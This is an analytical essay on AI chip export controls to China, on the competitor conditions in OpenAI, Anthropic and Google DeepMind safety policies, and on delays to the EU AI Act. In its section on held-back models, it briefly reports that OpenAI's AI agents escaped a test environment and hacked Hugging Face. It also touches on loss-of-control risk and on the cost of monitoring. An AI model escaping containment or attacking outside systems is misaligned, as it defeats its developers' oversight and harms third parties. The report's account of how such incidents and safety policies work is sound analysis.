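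### Chips designed to fit under each limit

The 2022 controls applied to chips that reached two limits at once. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the A100's speed, for exchanging data with other chips. The old computer controls had not covered the links between machines, and buyers had built clusters.

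The controls covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to get below just one. It slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to the A100's much faster successor and called the slowed version the H800.

In October 2023 Commerce dropped the link test, bringing both chips under the controls. It also added a limit on performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from getting around the rule by using many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits.

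| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Free until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

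Under the 2023 rule, restrictions began at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20's score of 2,368 was 32 points below the first limit, and its density of about 2.9 was about a tenth below the density required for the second. Neither rule measured memory speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 memory twice as fast as the A100's. Running a finished model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the H20 was good for running models, though poor for training them.

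### The H20 licence and the diffusion rule

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or link speeds, to China. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The government had imposed the requirement by letter, so it had no published rule to repeal when it changed its mind. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. The Washington Examiner noted that the government then took 15% of the revenue from H20 sales.

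Commerce was meanwhile abandoning a much broader restriction, the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule would have sorted the world's countries into tiers and set licensing terms for each. It also covered the weights of the most powerful models (the numbers a model learns in training) and contained the threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and partner governments. The rule remained in the regulations until Commerce formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, and in the meantime companies couldn't be sure which parts still mattered.

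Opponents of the diffusion rule warned that countries in the lower tiers would turn to Chinese suppliers, much as satellite buyers had turned to European ones. But in December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that a Chinese company owned and ran any large cluster of AI chips outside China.

### The H200, for a quarter of the revenue

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the U.S. government would take 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. Trump did not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

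The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a direct charge might not have survived in court. Instead, Nvidia would ship the chips to China through the United States, and the government would collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress may want to examine whether the government has the authority to take a share of licensed chip sales.

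Commerce wrote the decision into its rules in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the department would judge such applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The new policy covers chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits narrowly include the MI325X, made by Nvidia's American competitor AMD, and exclude Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

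Under the rule, sales of a chip to China could not exceed half of its sales in the United States, measured by total processing power, and could not leave American customers short of chips. The Chinese buyer needed procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

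The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the policy as a way to focus on sensitive users and uses without a sweeping ban. But a laboratory can confirm only what a chip does, and checking who uses it afterwards depends heavily on the buyer. The strictness of a case-by-case policy also depends on the people who apply it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

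### Approvals, deliveries and refusals

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China from December 2025 to May 2026, and Commerce approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, which account for 31% of the approved chips, are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to China's military. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), McGuire told Reuters that this "calls into question" whether Commerce had reviewed the security risks seriously. Commerce replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

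Few of these chips reached China. The licence records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

The main obstacle was the Chinese government. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said within days of Trump's announcement that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips (Transport Topics, *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*). By August Beijing was licensing imports case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received some chips. American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally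 reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved by May. This is consistent with Reuters's sources, who said several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

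On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had stepped down the week before in a scandal that drew attention to the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

A day before her announcement, Commerce had published a rule to limit Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips rented in other countries' data centres. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, possibly in such data centres. Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a total processing score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule also added licence requirements for AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying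 American companies.

According to Commerce's own press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). The administration had loosened the chip controls in January and tightened them in November, both times without Congress. It did not withdraw the January policy, which Commerce was still citing three days later as the basis for H200 licences, although Nvidia no longer wanted to use them.

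### The case for selling

White House officials decided to allow H200 exports to China partly because they thought Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was catching up. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* summarises a Bloomberg report on their reasoning. They had studied Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system and judged that it matched one of Nvidia's best systems. They also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. They considered options from banning exports to flooding the market with American chips to overwhelm Huawei, and chose a middle option.

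The second argument is that bans make Chinese developers less dependent on American chips. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving to another company's chips takes work. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they have to do that work, and Huawei gets their money and their help in improving its software. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a ban will therefore weaken American leadership in the end. Tech Policy Press describes Chinese companies that once preferred American chips and now design products for Chinese ones. In the break-even model, g stands for this harm from building up a foreign industry. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, makes a similar case against broad chip bans but would keep the controls on chipmaking machines.

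Finally, sales to China bring in money that Nvidia can spend on research. Huang put the Chinese market at $50 billion and said that conceding it would be a disservice to the United States.

The argument about money is the weakest of the three, because Nvidia can barely make enough chips for its American customers. If it loses a Chinese buyer, it can usually sell something else to another customer, so the cost of the ban (c in the model) is far below $50 billion. Restrictions that reach beyond China may cost more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. Even then, Kress expected demand for newer chips to protect the company's total revenue.

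The dependence argument is better, but it came too late. Chinese companies were buying Nvidia's chips before 2022, and the controls probably created much of the demand for Huawei's. Lifting the controls doesn't reverse that. Beijing has offered its chip industry incentives of up to $70 billion, and Huawei's founder says he is leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. After Washington cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025, a Chinese planner would have been foolish to rely on the H200. If Beijing reserves most of the market for Huawei anyway, the American ban adds little to g.

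The argument also assumes that each H200 sold in China replaces a Huawei chip. McGuire thinks Huawei can't make enough chips to satisfy Chinese demand. If he is right, Huawei will sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and American chips will add to China's total supply.

### Counting Huawei's chips

The estimates differ enormously, even within one government:

| Source of estimate | Finished chips, 2025 | Finished chips, 2026 |
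|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | |
| White House officials, December 2025 | | "a few million" |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

(Commerce's figure is for all of China's AI chips, and the White House's is for the 910C alone.)

Part of the difference arises because some people count dies and others count finished chips. An AI chip contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and usually stacks of very fast memory. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of dies a year if it made nothing else on its advanced production lines. But Huawei's 910C needs two dies, and fast memory is scarce. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make 1.5 million dies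 in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

Foreign parts also complicate the count. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and Huawei stockpiled South Korean memory. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, only 240,000 use fast memory made in China, 750,000 use a slower kind, and 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled memory. Estimates of what China can make by itself and what Huawei can ship could therefore differ several-fold and both be right.

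The estimates also suited the people who gave them. Commerce told Congress that China could make only 200,000 chips while describing how well the controls worked, and White House officials gave their figure while explaining why they had loosened them. McGuire has a stake as well, since he worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden. If Epoch AI is right, Commerce's figure for 2025 was a quarter of the true number and McGuire's middle case was half. The White House figure of a few million 910Cs in 2026 was even further off, since Epoch AI expects about 430,000.

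The officials' comparison of systems was also misleading, though not exactly false. A CloudMatrix contains 384 Huawei chips and the Nvidia system they compared it with has 72, so Huawei matched the performance by using about five times as many chips. This is a poor strategy for Huawei because it is short of chips. McGuire calculates that even on his high estimate, Huawei will have made fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, while Nvidia will have made almost 300,000 comparable ones. The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the assessments soon after the decision.

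Epoch AI measures Huawei's and Nvidia's output in equivalents of the H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip with the same processing power as the H200. Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

Satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia fit this account. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in the images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. They estimated that the chips now running there amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has about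 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The researchers used Epoch AI's own sales estimates to decide which chips were inside, so this isn't an independent check on Huawei's production. If all the approved American chips had arrived, they would have provided almost eleven times the site's computing capacity and roughly matched Huawei's entire output for the year.

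Comparisons with Nvidia's worldwide output can exaggerate the effect of the ban, however, because China doesn't have to match Nvidia to supply itself. The break-even model depends on s, the share of the denied supply that China can get elsewhere. Suppose that without controls Chinese buyers would take a fifth of Nvidia's output, about their share of its revenue before 2022. That would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, of which Huawei could supply 19%. If Huawei could make three million 910Cs, each worth 0.76 of an H100 as Cottier and Bye estimate, it could supply half.

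In the earlier example, a ban was still worth keeping at the first of those shares but worth nothing at the second. The other numbers in that example were invented, and this calculation leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from other Chinese makers, all of which raise s. Still, the choice between the two estimates of Huawei's output could have decided whether a ban was worth keeping.

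### Magnets, money and access

The administration restricted the H20 chip in April 2025 and relented in July. Huawei did not catch up in those three months, so competition with it can't explain the reversal. The trade war, however, had changed. In April China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them, which American carmakers and weapons makers need. Negotiators reached a truce in June, and Lutnick said in July that the H20's return was part of the deal over magnets.

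A clearer case began in September 2025, when the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China responded in October with broad new controls on rare earths. Three weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The agreement did not depend on a claim that Chinese firms could buy the same goods elsewhere.

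According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had previously refused to negotiate over its security controls, and some former officials objected when it began to. Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* that China has learned that Washington will back down under pressure, which weakens future controls. Negotiating over controls also gives the other side a reason to create new restrictions to trade.

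McGuire thought Beijing was bargaining too, and had refused the H20 to get a better chip. China was then offered a much better chip, and refused most of those as well. It may have been holding out for Blackwell, but Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University gives a simpler explanation, that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips.

The H200 decision is harder to explain. Officials cited Huawei, and they continued to restrict Blackwell chips, which had no Chinese rival. But if competition had determined which chips could be sold, officials would have allowed only those Huawei could match, and Huawei's published plans included nothing better than the H200 until the end of 2027. Government revenue seems too small to be the main motive. A 25% share of $2.4 billion is $600 million, and that was for three months in which chips were being shipped.

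Lobbying probably mattered more than Huawei's progress. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had pressed the White House to lift the restriction, reportedly with help from other technology executives close to the president, and a single decision in Washington could lift it. Huawei's progress most likely gave a security argument to officials who already wanted to allow sales. They might have approved Nvidia's H200 chip without that argument, but they would have had more trouble defending the decision to Republicans in Congress.

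### Bills to limit the president's discretion

Many of those Republicans were unhappy anyway, though few said so in public, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). On December 19, 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. It would treat chip sales to adversaries like arms sales, which Congress has reviewed since 1976. The administration would have to notify Congress of sales of any chip at least as capable as the H20, and lawmakers would have 30 days to respond, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

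The White House opposed the bill. *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* reports that during a media campaign against it in January, Sacks reposted a claim that Trump's opponents and former Obama and Biden staff were behind the bill. One of the article's sources thought the campaign had improved the bill's chances. The committee approved it on January 21 by 42 votes to 2 (Roll Call, 2026).

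The last public step appears to have come in June, when Mast submitted an amendment with detailed chip limits to the House Rules Committee (2026). It repeats the processing limits that the H20 fell below, but adds a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second, which the H20 exceeds almost threefold. It would also let officials update the limits after two years. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that their chips stay in authorised places. It was still moving through Congress in April, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

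Mast's bill is much milder than the 1998 satellite statute, which took the decision away from the president. In an arms-sale review, Congress has to pass a resolution to stop a sale, and the president can veto that resolution. A similar procedure for chips would mostly delay sales and draw public attention to them.

The 2018 export control statute let Mast publish the licence records without a new law. He did so on November 19, 2026, almost six months after the last approvals they list.

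## Promises that depend on competitors: AI companies' safety policies

The president loosened the chip controls without a vote in Congress, and an AI company can loosen its own safety policy even more easily. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and one other officer propose changes and the board approves them. Companies still write these policies themselves, though some state laws now hold them to parts of what they publish.

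A safety policy lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, explains how the company will test for them, and promises safeguards or a halt if they appear. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted a policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical policy, sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches "High" if, for instance, it could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it could break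 into many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" in that case until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

The April 2025 framework also contains a competitor clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously" confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

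OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions, and no outsider has to agree that the rival was careless. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

When OpenAI's advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' dangerous models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how this comparison affects the decision or to keep its safeguards stronger than those companies'. In principle, a careless release by another company could lower OpenAI's standard without anyone invoking the competitor clause.

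The same revision stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk because OpenAI had concluded that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm. That decision did not depend on competitors. The competitor clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives reasons for most of the changes, and few of them concern rivals:

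| Version | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time for better tests |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Current security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by employees adds little to the risks at this level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | One company's pause could leave the world less safe |
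| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, instead of all with regular clearance | The reports contain highly sensitive information, and the company is growing |

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic says that it will, by itself, keep up its existing protections and publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

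Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the model is safe, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If every relevant competitor can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their precautions. Both promises apply only to models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

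Anthropic was open about the role of competition. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. The company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

These explanations are more credible than a chip exporter's claims about foreign suppliers, because Anthropic had built its reputation on safety and the admission was embarrassing. Still, a company that loosens a promise to earn more revenue looks better if it blames its rivals. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which careful companies stop and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". It therefore loosened its promise because of what competitors might do, and software companies had made a similar argument about future foreign encryption.

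Anthropic had also found its old lists of required safeguards "overly rigid", which explains why it rewrote them. But it could have rewritten them and still promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Expected competition best explains why the promise now depends on them.

### Google's two changes on one day

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. The April 2026 update added another kind of capability level and a stricter security standard. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update improved the framework, but the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

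Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2.0 of its safety policy on February 4, 2025. If a model posed a serious risk that the company had not reduced, it said it would aim to share information with governments where that would help make AI safe, but it did not promise to stop. It also warned that Google's adoption of the policy's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. This condition is looser than OpenAI's clause, because it sets no particular trigger and doesn't require Google to stay ahead of the least careful company.

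On the same day, Google revised its AI principles to remove a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They did not argue that the banned uses had become safer. Google also stood to gain military contracts, so their explanation doesn't show whether competition between countries or the prospect of contracts mattered more.

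### Can two companies release each other?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both depend on competitors, but they start from opposite ends:

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise if it knows nothing about rivals | Full safeguards, or a halt | Existing protections and regular risk reports |
| What changes the promise | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals are careful |
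| Effect | Looser | Stricter |
| Who judges | OpenAI's leaders | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| Publicity | OpenAI must announce the change | Anthropic must discuss rivals in its risk report if they are part of its case for going ahead, but can redact details |

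Each policy's default matters because companies know little about each other. OpenAI's full promise stands unless it can tell that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic has no promise to match its rivals unless it can tell that they have been careful.

Suppose companies A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's, and each blocks 80% of dangerous requests. If they can measure each other's safeguards accurately, neither can use the clause. Even if B dropped to 75%, A would have to stay above 75%, and B couldn't use A's change to justify going lower.

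Suppose each company underestimates the other by 10 percentage points and keeps its own safeguards 5 points above its estimate. A thinks B blocks only 70%, so it drops to 75%. B thinks A now blocks 65%, so it drops to 70%. A then drops to 65% and B to 60%. Each sincerely believes it is the more careful company. The standard falls at each step by the error minus the margin, so the companies can keep lowering each other's safeguards this way only if the error is larger than the margin. The condition about overall risk might not stop them, since each 5-point step can look harmless.

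Competition makes such errors more likely because companies withhold information that rivals could use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an unusually well-informed outside check. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. A competitor judging Anthropic's precautions would have to do so without it.

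Under these promises, a third company can lead A and B to weaken their safeguards even if nobody makes an error. If C releases a similar model that blocks 40% of dangerous requests, A and B can both drop to blocking just over 40%, provided they judge that the overall risk barely rises. The least careful company then sets the standard, as the most permissive foreign seller can under the imaging rule.

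Two companies with policies like Anthropic's can commit each other to more but can't release each other from their promises, because neither has promised much to begin with. If each shows the other strong evidence of caution, both must match it, but if both wait for evidence, neither has to do anything, even if both would prefer restraint, as in the assurance game. One secretive competitor is also enough to stop Anthropic's matching promise from applying, because the promise requires strong evidence about all competitors.

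### Would one company's restraint help?

Anthropic's defence is that if careful companies stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful companies would also lose the advanced models they need for safety research and, with those models, much of their influence.

The strength of this defence depends on the danger. If A's model refuses to help with a cyberattack and B's equally capable model will help, the attacker uses B's. In the break-even model, the share of supply available elsewhere is close to 1, so A's safeguard prevents little. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, B's carelessness doesn't make A's model safer. The risks add up, as they do for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. OpenAI's clause covers both kinds of danger, including models that can improve themselves. Its condition about overall risk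 should prevent the company from using the clause when the danger is loss of control, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

Critics reply that a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep, and this one is hardest to keep when a competitor is about to get ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that after Anthropic's February revision, many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asks why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

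The critics are right that a conditional promise gives little assurance. But the old promise gave less assurance than it seemed to, since Anthropic could delete it and did. The new policy probably describes more accurately how the company will behave. However, the old one made backing down harder, because Anthropic had to revise a well-known promise in public and take the criticism. Under the new policy, the company can keep developing a risky model because rivals are doing the same, without breaking its promise.

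### Two models that companies held back

In April 2026, two months after dropping the unconditional promise, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at hacking. It gave access to selected organizations so they could secure their software. The decision seems to have been voluntary rather than required by its policy. The July version of the policy lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks.

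A lead over competitors may have made this restraint easier. In a June review, Epoch AI estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A company with a large lead can wait without losing customers to an equivalent product. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its policy, which commits it to delay while it is ahead.

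On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The release loosened the restriction on access, but the safeguards replaced part of it. Rivals catching up is probably not the whole explanation, because a seven-month lead should not have disappeared in two months, though a lead over the trend is not necessarily a lead over OpenAI. The new safeguards better explain the form of the release, because they let Anthropic sell the model while still limiting its most dangerous uses.

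Commercial pressure may have affected the timing even without an equal rival. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings. A company preparing such an offering has good reason not to withhold its best product from most customers for long.

OpenAI held back a model that August. In July its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still delaying its largest planned run. *OpenAI says it paused AI training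 for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety concerns.

The pause was expensive. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring alone required about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company did not cite any rival's conduct as a reason to do less, so the episode is evidence against the view that competitive pressure always loosens restrictions.

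But the framework's wording was "halt further development", and some Astra training continued under stricter controls. That may have complied with the framework, because the halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards it considers adequate. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but in August it was still promising a revision. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but after such a public failure it is hard to know what the policy would have achieved by itself.

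### Slowing down together

A joint slowdown would address companies' fear of being the only one to stop. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

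On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis all endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Amodei's plan also includes a condition about competitors. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, mainly China, because unrestrained Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. With a nine-month lead, for example, American companies could work at half speed for eighteen months before China caught up. The plan therefore depends on estimating a rival's progress, and the wide disagreement over Huawei's chips shows how unreliable such estimates can be.

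David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A leader does benefit if every company keeps its current position. Altman and Musk had less to gain from that, so their support is some evidence that the concern was sincere, though endorsing an essay required no sacrifice from them.

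Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation as well as voluntary measures.

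That month, Pachocki proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which would rely less on governments. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. The laboratories could adopt these limits without a treaty or a new law, but nobody could then force a company to stop when it reached one. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which makes it easier for competitors to judge how far ahead the company is, but not how good its safeguards are.

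## Duties postponed before they apply: AI laws

Unlike a company's promise, a law can bind every company at once, but only from the day it applies. Legislators often set that day a year or more ahead so that companies and regulators can prepare. This also gives legislators time to delay or narrow the law before anyone has benefited from it.

As with export controls, the companies that bear the cost of the law notice its effects more than the people who benefit, and many of those companies organised to fight it before it passed. If a hiring program wrongly rejects someone in 2027, she is unlikely to learn that a rule due in 2026 might have exposed the fault, or to complain about the delay.

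Lobbying can also save a company more money before a duty takes effect. Take a hypothetical duty that costs a company €10 million to set up and €1 million a year to maintain. If legislators drop it before the company has prepared, the company saves both amounts. Once the company has spent the €10 million, repeal saves it only €1 million a year, and it may even want the law to stay, because new competitors would have to spend the €10 million too. Expecting a delay also makes one more likely, because companies have less reason to prepare, and legislators are reluctant to enforce a date that most companies will miss.

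### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act took effect on August 1, 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. Its strictest rules for permitted products cover "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, education or border control. Others are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and toys. Developers must manage these systems' risks, document how they work, make human oversight possible and show that the systems meet the requirements before selling them.

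None of these duties has applied yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first was due to apply.

| | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk safety components | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
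| Machine-readable labels on AI output, for generators already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | 4 months |
| Ban on "nudification" systems | None | December 2, 2026 | New rule |

The delay will be permanent for some products. The Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, and the amendment extends this to every later copy of the same model. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling it for years without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Software changes often, so the exemption will probably matter most for products that companies rarely update.

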